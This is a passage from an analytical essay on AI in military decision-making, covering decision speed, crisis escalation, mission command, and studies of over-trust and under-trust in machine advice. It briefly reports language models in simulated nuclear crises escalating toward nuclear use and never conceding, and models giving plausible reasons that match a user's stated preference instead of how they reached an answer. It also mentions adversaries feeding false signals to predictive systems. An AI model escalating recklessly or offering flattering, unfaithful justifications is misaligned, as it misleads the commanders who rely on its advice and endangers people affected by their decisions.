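Daniels's strongest point is that the best moment to act may come later than the earliest possible one, and that a force that runs through its cycle too fast can lose touch with what the enemy is doing. An ambush opened as soon as the first vehicle appears lets the rest of the column escape. Speed does give a force the choice of waiting, but that helps only if commanders feel free to wait, and the Department of War has ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time metrics" for its leading AI projects. Under such a metric, a commander who was ready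 at noon and rightly waited until four gets no credit for waiting.

Daniels presents arguments but no experiment of his own, and his remarks about the technical limits of AI date from 2021. The objection about timing would hold even if the software made no mistakes.

### Faster mistakes

HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, points out that Boyd did not think speed alone was enough, and speed helps even less when a force's own orientation is wrong. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, likewise holds that a decision's value depends on both its speed and whether the institution's understanding has kept up with events.

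In an invented example, analysts misunderstand what a certain type of building is for, so 2 percent of the targets on their list are wrong, and damage assessments take five days to reveal the mistake. At 30 strikes a day, the force hits three wrong targets in those five days. At 340 a day, roughly the reported pace in Iran, it hits 34. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the force hits more wrong targets at the higher pace because its damage assessments are no faster.

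Supporters of AI can answer that software could also shorten the assessment. If the five days fell in the same proportion, to less than half a day, the force would again hit only three wrong targets before correcting itself. But evidence of what a building was used for often comes from people on the ground, and it takes longer to arrive than drone footage of the damage.

White fears that automation will remove this correction from the cycle. In White's account, software first merges observing and orienting into "recognition", then forecasts the enemy's moves, and finally acts on any forecast whose confidence score passes a set level. White calls the result "predict-act". Such a system may predict events correctly without modelling their causes, so an enemy who knows what it reacts to can feed it false signals and provoke the response they want. A commenter on the article objected that White's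 first stage doesn't speed up orientation and may bypass it, which seems right if orientation is what Boyd described. White's working examples are air-defence systems and drones that guide themselves in their final approach, and the article gives no case of a headquarters that runs a campaign this way.

The people who check AI outputs can fall behind well before anyone removes them from the process. Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that AI raises the tempo and adds fabricated outputs and misclassifications just as stress and compressed timelines make human decisions less reliable. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics gave a similar warning about targeting at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Their concern is reasonable, but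 neither their warning nor the published DASH results show how much accuracy a staff loses for each minute it saves.

### Johnson's case for human commanders

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that commanders matter more as software takes over more of the decision loop. He separates prediction, which means filling in missing information from data, from judgement, which means deciding what to do. Automation works well when the information is good and the judgement is fairly predictable. In war the information is often poor and the enemy changes the rules, so somebody must notice when the software is pursuing a goal that no longer suits the situation.

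Johnson thinks that limiting AI to small tactical decisions, which many people would accept, will not keep it out of strategy, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. A patrol that fires on the wrong vehicle at a border can start a crisis between governments. If software shaped the patrol's decision, it also shaped the crisis, even though no national leader consulted it. Johnson concludes that people need to be more involved along the whole chain of command.

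Johnson supports this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are, where tight coupling means that a failure in one part quickly affects the next. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, but tightly coupled ones need central control because there is no time to improvise. A system that is both therefore has incompatible needs. Speeding up a network of sensors, software and headquarters couples its parts more tightly because it removes the pauses in which somebody might have caught an error.

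There are two good replies to Johnson. First, Johnson was writing about narrow systems trained on fixed data, and often asserted that machines lack intuition or flexibility without testing the claim. Current models cope with unfamiliar problems far better than those of 2022, so the line between prediction and judgement may have moved. Second, people are also unreliable under pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), though mostly about the dangers, grants that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational.

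These replies weaken Johnson's claims about what machines can't do. They do less to weaken the claim about tactical decisions and their strategic effects, which would hold even if the software were very good. But Johnson shows only that human judgement will be needed, not that anyone will have time to use it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to think, and he correctly treated a computer's warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. A faster warning system connected to a faster response might not have given him that time.

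### When both sides speed up

A faster cycle may help one side in a battle but leave both sides worse off in a crisis. Governments in a crisis need time to verify reports, find out whether an incident was deliberate, send signals and wait for an answer. A hotline is of little use if one side must respond before the other can translate the message. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that shorter decision times raise the risk of error and undermine tools such as hotlines.

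Suppose a radar operator in one country mistakes a civilian aircraft for a bomber. If both militaries need an hour to prepare a response, a phone call can clear up the mistake. If each can respond in five minutes and knows that the other can too, waiting for the call becomes risky even if neither side wants a war, since the other may strike first in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a study of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, makes the related point that automated systems, human decisions, missing information and pressure to respond can interact to cause escalation without a machine first deciding to fight.

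White compares this with the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. White proposes circuit-breakers and automatic responses that default to restraint. But a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, while two enemies have no common authority that could stop them both. Each would have to install its own circuit-breaker and trust the other to do the same.

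A failure in the software can lead to escalation in more than one way. CSET's *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three:

- Accidental escalation, when an attack that uses or interferes with an AI system has effects that nobody foresaw.
- Inadvertent escalation, when leaders make a bad decision because a system was insecure, badly trained or used for the wrong task.
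- Deliberate escalation, when a state discovers that somebody has compromised its AI, fears for the survival of important weapons and chooses to act while it still can.

Faster cycles worsen all three by leaving less time to find out what went wrong.

Faster analysis could also make a crisis safer. Suppose a government has 20 minutes between the first warning of a missile and its impact, and analysts need 12 of them to judge whether the warning is real, which leaves leaders eight. If AI cuts the analysis to three minutes, leaders have 17. The software reduces the danger if they use the extra nine minutes to deliberate, and increases it if the military plans to launch nine minutes sooner. An adversary can't easily tell which the government has chosen, and may prepare for the earlier launch.

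The evidence is suggestive at best. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation and weaker deterrence, and machines responded to de-escalatory signals less well than people might have. But this was a single wargame, and its results reflect its designers' assumptions about machines that did not yet exist.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, King's College London, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne scored their actions on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Claude Sonnet 4's stayed around 850 in both, so the effect of a deadline depended heavily on the model. No model chose any of the eight options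 for making a concession.

These results are alarming for anyone who would ask such a model for advice in a crisis, but they are weak evidence about the effects of faster staff work. Whichever side was behind at the deadline lost for good, so it had a reason to gamble however long it had to think. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate their effect from that of other features of those scenarios. The players were also all models. No one has yet observed two nuclear-armed states with AI-assisted staffs in a real crisis, and the case that faster decisions are dangerous rests mainly on the reasoning about lost time.

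### Mission command

Fuller and faster information also changes who makes decisions. Most Western armies aspire to mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, within the commander's intent. Boyd described it as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's purpose and the superior allows wide freedom in return. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, Prussian generals developed the practice in the 19th century largely because armies had become too fast and too spread out for anyone to direct a battle from the centre.

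If that were the only reason for mission command, AI could make it unnecessary. A general with a live map of every platoon may see more than the lieutenant on the spot. Johnson expects such generals to interfere, and calls them "tactical generals". They are the opposite of the "strategic corporal", a term that Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, introduced in the 1990s for junior leaders whose decisions can have strategic consequences. Less advanced software already encourages centralisation. The French Army has observed that "centralising digital tools" can slow, paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative.

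Central control can also be slower, even with perfect information. Suppose each of 12 companies needs a decision and a general takes five minutes over each one. The last company waits an hour. If the company commanders decide for themselves, all 12 finish in five minutes. Software that cut the general's time to one minute per company would still leave the last one waiting 12 minutes. A headquarters that centralises decisions because it has faster software may therefore slow them down.

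Junior officers who are used to instructions from above also get little practice in deciding alone, which they will need when the enemy jams their communications. An enemy has good reason to do so if the force depends on its general. Johnson also sees a danger in leaving decisions to junior leaders, who may have to judge the software's reliability, its ethics and the wider politics of a situation during a fight. Some may alter the software or ignore its advice in ways that conflict with what their superiors want.

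The Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* is more hopeful. Mission command requires quick decisions under uncertainty, and AI can help by managing the differences in what superiors and subordinates know. A company commander who can see on a shared map that the neighbouring unit has stopped doesn't have to ask headquarters whether to go on. But the same map can help a general interfere or a captain act alone, so armies will probably get more of whichever habit they already reward. This is a judgement about organisations, and no trial has compared the two uses of the software.

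White proposes that commanders also state in their intent how confident a system must be before it acts. They would demand near-certainty in a tense stand-off and less in a fast defensive battle. This would at least make them responsible for a number that an engineer might otherwise choose. But the number does not convey the purpose of the order. A company commander who finds the bridge already destroyed can ask what it was for and look for a ford, while a 95 percent threshold only sets how certain a program must be that it has found the bridge.

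## Do officers trust machine recommendations too much or too little?

A commander who sets a confidence threshold for a system, as White proposes, still depends on people to judge when to believe its output, and they can trust it too little or too much. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner even though their combat system was recording that it was climbing along a civilian route. In 2003 American Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft that their system had misclassified as incoming missiles. Experiments with military participants have found that they follow software blindly less often than many critics expected. But these experiments have mostly tested quick decisions about an image or a single strike, and officers may behave differently after months of planning with a system that is usually right.

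### Trust, reliance and their errors

Trust is an attitude toward a machine's advice, while reliance is the act of using it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, links the two closely by defining trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. In practice, an officer may use a system without trusting it, out of obedience or for lack of time, and Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve systems they do not trust. The number of people using a system, which the Pentagon counts for Maven, is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it.

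Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is for the task and conditions at hand. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) traces the idea to research on automation at work, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. Calibrated trust can be very high. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who are told by the US Navy to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and a pilot who grabs the stick out of caution makes a crash more likely.

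Automation bias, or relying on a machine too much, produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An analyst who confirms a farm truck that Maven has wrongly marked as a target makes an error of commission. An analyst who misses a launcher in a wood, having never looked there because the software marked nothing, makes an error of omission.

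Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault. A person rejects machine advice that is sound, or trusts it less than its record warrants.

To prove automation bias, a researcher has to show that a person had good reason to doubt the machine's advice or relied on it more than its record justified. One bad outcome does not prove that someone trusted the machine too much or too little. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and nobody can tell which five answers are wrong, a person who always follows it will make five mistakes but may have no better policy.

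### Why the right level of trust changes with the place

Suppose a detector correctly marks 95 percent of hostile vehicles as hostile (its sensitivity) and wrongly marks 5 percent of harmless ones. It examines 1,000 vehicles in a city where 2 percent are hostile, then 1,000 near a front line where half are.

| | City, 2% hostile | Front line, 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles marked | 19 of 20 | 475 of 500 |
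| Harmless vehicles marked | 49 of 980 | 25 of 500 |
| Marks that are right | 19 of 68, or 28% | 475 of 500, or 95% |
| Unmarked vehicles that are hostile | 1 of 932, or 0.1% | 25 of 500, or 5% |

The detector classifies 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly in each place, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate. But an analyst in the city who believed every mark would be wrong about more than seven in ten of the marked vehicles.

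The last row shows the opposite pattern. An unmarked vehicle in the city is almost certainly harmless, while near the front one in 20 is hostile. An analyst who moves from the front to the city should therefore trust the marks much less and the absence of a mark somewhat more. Neither a general feeling that the detector is "good" nor experience gained in a different setting helps the analyst make this adjustment.

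In practice, the detector's error rates would also vary from place to place, so an analyst would have to adjust for both, often without knowing either number.

### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

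The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members had reported it descending towards them. One operator had also reported a military code, which may well have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

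Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Vincennes as a case of harmful algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. That overstates what Aegis did. It supplied correct measurements but did not label the aircraft an airliner, and the crew assigned the identity. The measurements were also awkward to use. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number at their consoles and compare several readings to see that it was rising.

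In the middle of a gun battle, the crew failed to use good data that contradicted what they expected to see, rather than refusing a clear recommendation. Boyd would have called this a failure of orientation. Relying more on the machine would probably have saved the aircraft.

In March 2003, a Patriot missile crew near the Kuwaiti border relied on its system's mistaken identification of a British Tornado and shot the aircraft down as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The system had chosen that symbol from the aircraft's flight path, using criteria that the inquiry judged too broad. It had also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received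 no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had covered generic threats but had not focused on recognising false alarms. In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

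Firing on the Tornado was an error of commission. It is harder to say whether it was automation bias, because the missing reply seemed to confirm the symbol and the crew believed they had seconds to live. The base rate should have made them doubt the symbol, since anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft and Iraq's air force stayed on the ground during the invasion. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. The radars therefore had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

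The board also found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues argue, about decision support generally, that when standing procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is the organisation rather than a bias in the operator. That seems right for Patriot, and it means that researchers who tested individual soldiers could miss automation bias that an army had built into its procedures. A commander who knew only the Patriot cases might tell crews to trust their own judgement over the computer, which is roughly what went wrong on the Vincennes.

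### Does knowing about AI make people trust it more?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice on a simple military task. In 2022, they surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

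Each participant saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed how to identify the aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden.

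After most answers, participants received a recommendation. The survey described its source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's "AI background", which combined factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it from news and conversation, and experience using AI or programming.

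The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least AI background, 25 percent among those with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. The researchers had expected this rise and fall. Their explanation draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overrate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too readily, and those who know more can see its limits.

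The curve is plausible, but it shows how often participants switched, regardless of whether the advice was right. Someone who switches less often may be resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice. The aid was right only about half the time, because the researchers randomly assigned correct and incorrect recommendations in roughly equal numbers. An "extensively tested" aid was no more accurate than one still in testing. This design is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a description, but it gave participants no accurate record of the aid's performance to help them decide how much to trust it.

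The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, and the average score for AI background was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another result is better evidence of calibration. Horowitz and Kahn looked at how often people who had done poorly in practice went from a wrong answer to a right one when they switched after AI advice. The share of such switches rose from around half to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped people choose when to follow its advice, at least if they were bad at the task.

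Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and the person's ability. People switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. After AI advice, those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got every one right.

### West Point cadets against civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of extra credit for taking part. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

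The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, and 14 percent of them answered both knowledge questions correctly. More cadets than civilians thought that AI had many beneficial applications, but more also thought that it was dangerous. Civilians tended to agree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while cadets tended slightly to disagree.

To measure the two errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

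| Result for AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected right advice, share of all trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows divide each count by all the trials, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The last row uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. On that measure, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12 and civilians between one time in five and one in six. The true rate could plausibly be from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

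The second row may not support Kahn and colleagues' interpretation that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias, because its counts appear to include almost every easier trial with AI advice, even if the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The paper describes selecting trials in which the AI contradicted that answer. But 702 civilians doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 percent of them, would produce roughly 1,580 trials with advice in total, and the paper reports 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519, against a reported 516.

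If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. About 258 of the cadets' trials would have contained correct advice, so 229 "rejections" would mean that they ignored it 89 percent of the time. That is hard to believe unless most of them had already given the same answer. The real rate of aversion is probably much lower than the figure of 44 percent of all trials suggests. The similar totals could also hide a difference between the groups, because cadets were better at the task and probably disagreed with correct advice less often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

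The finding on wrong advice is stronger, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives that idea limited support, since being a cadet predicted whether someone followed wrong advice, but AI background and attitudes to AI did not.

Skill and effort could also explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference. But it may not fully account for effort, since some of the civilian survey volunteers may have clicked through without trying, while the cadets' course director had asked them to take part.

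Cadets did seem to calibrate their trust in one respect, switching in 8.5 percent of trials when the survey described the aid as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it described the aid as still in testing. Civilians switched at almost the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The paper's summary statistics put overall switching about twice as high in both groups, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages. Testing ought to affect trust, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the aid was right.

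The test also left out much of what an officer does. The participants were cadets, and matching an aircraft's wings to a guide is a small task with a definite answer. The two surveys took place three years apart, and ChatGPT became widely known in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this should not affect an image task, but it may have affected how young people respond to the word "AI". The test could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to revise their answers in rounds without a recommendation. These errors, in which people miss what the software fails to mark, may be the more serious danger for analysts who have far more imagery than they can watch.

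### When the question is whether to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close copy of an AI system used in targeting. Shereshevsky (2026), who did this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experiments found no evidence of automation bias.

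Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers often assume, without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp whatever the machine suggests. The experiment is a fair response because it does test this. But preferring a human source counts as aversion to the software only if the software is at least as reliable as the officers; otherwise, the extra caution is justified. Comparing approval rates for the two sources also cannot show whether participants approved the right strikes, since they might approve too many from both.

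Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) added that people may act differently when they know researchers are watching. A person working through a long list of strikes at the end of a night shift has less energy and less reason to think carefully about each one than when considering a single strike in an experiment.

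An Australian experiment found neither excessive trust in machine recommendations nor aversion to them. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short films to 81 trainee officers, who played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In each film a stranger approached friendly troops, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a phone or camera. Some films had on-screen labels like those of a commercial image-recognition product, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot, under orders to positively identify hostile intent first.

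The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees, whether right or wrong, apparently because the trainees trusted what they saw themselves. A sample of 81 could easily miss a small effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, also limit the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they can see.

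A gunner can check the label "rifle" against the object in a person's hands, but a staff officer usually has no equally direct way to check a map symbol that Maven assembled from radar, satellite images and intercepted calls. If people ignore software mainly when they can see for themselves, these experiments probably understate how much officers rely on it in planning.

### What makes American officers trust AI?

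In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed the attitudes of a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many with decades of service. Each officer read and rated nine versions of a scenario in which the Army adopts a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The survey randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much a person controlled it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the rating when the others vary too.

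On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person shared control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. The highest number of civilian deaths reduced trust to 0.47, the largest effect in the study. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is surprising because officials often cite competition with both countries to justify military AI.

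Trust rose with precision, as calibrated trust should, which is reassuring. But some of the other effects seem to reflect approval instead. A weapon that works as expected and kills many civilians is reliable in Lushenko's sense, yet an officer may properly refuse to use it. The ratings probably combine officers' judgments about whether the weapon will work with their judgments about whether it should be used.

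One officer told Lushenko, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this is uncalibrated, because at some point the officer's trust would stop responding to evidence. It could also be a sound professional habit in someone who has seen equipment fail. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports similar doubts among service members about the value of teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal enemy.

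These officers were rating descriptions, so the survey cannot show what they would do with an actual recommendation. The survey also described a technology that the Army had already used and gave the results, information that an officer choosing between plans does not have. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did have to act on advice before they knew whether it was right, but they had much less military knowledge.

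### Do staffs trust language models too much?

Few experiments on trust have studied working staffs using language models. The US Army's staff college reported faster war games with an LLM, and Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) adds that novice planners applied doctrine more deeply. Neither result measures how often students accepted a wrong answer. Measuring that would require planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many the staff caught, perhaps in the first week and again after three months.

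Practitioners' accounts differ. The 101st Airborne's section chiefs read their drafts sceptically, whereas Denzel has seen staffs accept a coherent recommendation too readily. Neither account can show which response is more common.

Officers may rely more on the models as the models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 travel times and found no mistakes will probably check the next one less carefully. This is often sensible, since checking takes time. But it means the rare mistakes of the most reliable system may be the hardest for the staff to catch.

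Planning recommendations raise a further problem, because a planning question may have no right answer. Calibrating trust means comparing how trustworthy a system seems with how trustworthy it is, which requires someone to be able to tell whether its outputs were correct. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust suits what they call small-world problems, in which people know the possible states, the options and the goals, but is poorly suited to large-world problems, in which even the goals may be unsettled.

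Staff can check only some parts of an operation order against what happened. They can compare the predicted travel time and fuel use with what the convoy actually needed, and over many operations they could learn how far to trust the model on both. But if the model recommends attacking from the north and the commander agrees, nobody finds out how an attack from the south would have gone, so the outcome does not prove whether the advice was good.

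Benk and Sokol offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Their point matters for planning because officers are likely to base their confidence in a model on the parts of its output they can check. A model that has been right about roads and fuel for six months may seem to deserve the same trust about where to attack, although that record is little evidence that it does.

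## How can reliance on a system be kept in line with its reliability?

An officer who has seen a model get travel times and fuel right for six months still has to find out when to rely on it for anything else. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a paper from CSET, offer commanders a framework for this. It has three parts:

- Scope. The commander asks what the system is for and whether the present situation resembles the one its developers trained and tested it for. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land from the laws of physics, but no such laws predict an uprising.
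- Data. The commander asks whether the training data support the system's conclusions. One busy sensor may dominate the picture, an enemy may plant false signals, and there may be only a few hundred past examples of a rare event.
- Human-machine interaction. The commander asks what the staff and the software do well and badly together, especially under stress.

The paper then makes five recommendations:

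1. Commanders should decide when, where and under what conditions a unit may use a system, and withdraw permission when conditions change.
2. Operators should train and qualify, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal decisions.
3. Leaders should keep re-certifying that the whole unit can use the system to carry out the commander's intent.
4. Each unit should have a Responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer.
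5. Units should record errors and harm in a central repository.

All five concern people and organisations rather than the software. The paper doesn't test any of them, and most of the evidence on them comes from medicine and online experiments, in which the questions have known answers.

### Testing and scope

Testing a system in the conditions where it will be used can show a unit where it fails before anyone depends on it. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in satellite images of Houston. It may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, much as Maven did worse outside the desert.

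Thorough testing takes a lot of work. A unit that expects three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two sensors would have 18 combinations to test. If each combination needs the 59 clean runs that Bagci and colleagues calculated for a 5 percent limit, the total is 1,062 runs. Planning tools are even harder to test. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, except those based on physics.

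A written statement of scope, based on the test results, should tell users what the system is for and when to stop using it. A tool that summarises reports may suit a trained intelligence officer, who can notice a missing indicator, but not a senior commander without that background. The US Navy already sets limits of this kind for its Phalanx gun, and crews switch on the automatic mode only under strict conditions and by a set procedure.

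A chatbot is harder to limit because it will try to answer almost any question. If a unit approves one for summarising reports, a planner can still ask it to rank three plans unless the software blocks the request. Users may also go outside the approved conditions without noticing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting* that militaries generally lack tools that detect AI failures automatically or alert operators when errors become more likely.

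### Confidence, data age and explanations

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. A score of 90 percent is accurate if about nine in ten of the outputs that carry it are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that neural networks often fail this test and can give high scores to wrong outputs. A unit can check the scores against its own records. If only 140 of 200 detections marked "90 percent" were right, analysts should read that score as 70 percent.

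Even accurate confidence scores may not lead to better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which the scores helped people adjust their trust but did not, on their own, improve the decisions that people and AI made together. In a similar study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence, which may explain why the scores did not help. For example, fog can hide a vehicle from both a detector and an analyst. Hedged wording made people accept less advice but did not make them more accurate.

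A confidence score also doesn't show how old the information is. If a drone identified a mobile launcher 40 minutes ago and the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, it could now be almost 27 kilometres away. The identification may still have a confidence score of 95 percent even though the position on the map is nearly worthless. Showing the time of the last sighting beside each symbol would be easy. Probasco and colleagues tell commanders to ask how often a system's data is updated, but they cite no experiment on displaying the data's age.

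Adding explanations to AI advice improves performance very little on average, though designers often hope it will help users spot bad advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no support by about half a standard deviation, but better than people who received the advice alone by only 0.09 of a standard deviation. If scores typically varied by 10 percentage points, that smaller gain would be less than one point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, it was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

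Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also reading its explanation, but their confidence went up. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Some users took the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system was trustworthy, and longer explanations seemed more plausible.

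Apparent improvements in how people rely on a system can also be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. The rate rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent when the AI gave explanations and separate advice for each type of data. But the AI was right in 75 percent of cases, so people could improve their score just by agreeing with it more often. This accounted for almost the whole gain, and people had become no better at telling good advice from bad.

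Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check, as in a maze-solving experiment that Romeo and Conti describe. For a planning staff, a route drawn on the map with each bridge's load limit is probably more useful than a paragraph on why the route is sound, because an engineer can check the limits.

### Fluent errors and invented reasons

LLMs make both problems worse, because they write a wrong travel time as fluently as a right one and can give a reason for either. Probasco and colleagues warn that these reasons may match what the user expects instead of showing how the model reached its answer. Suppose a planner's prompt mentions that the commander likes the northern route, and the model recommends that route, citing cover, surprise and firm ground. All three reasons may be true, but checking them won't reveal whether the commander's preference produced the answer.

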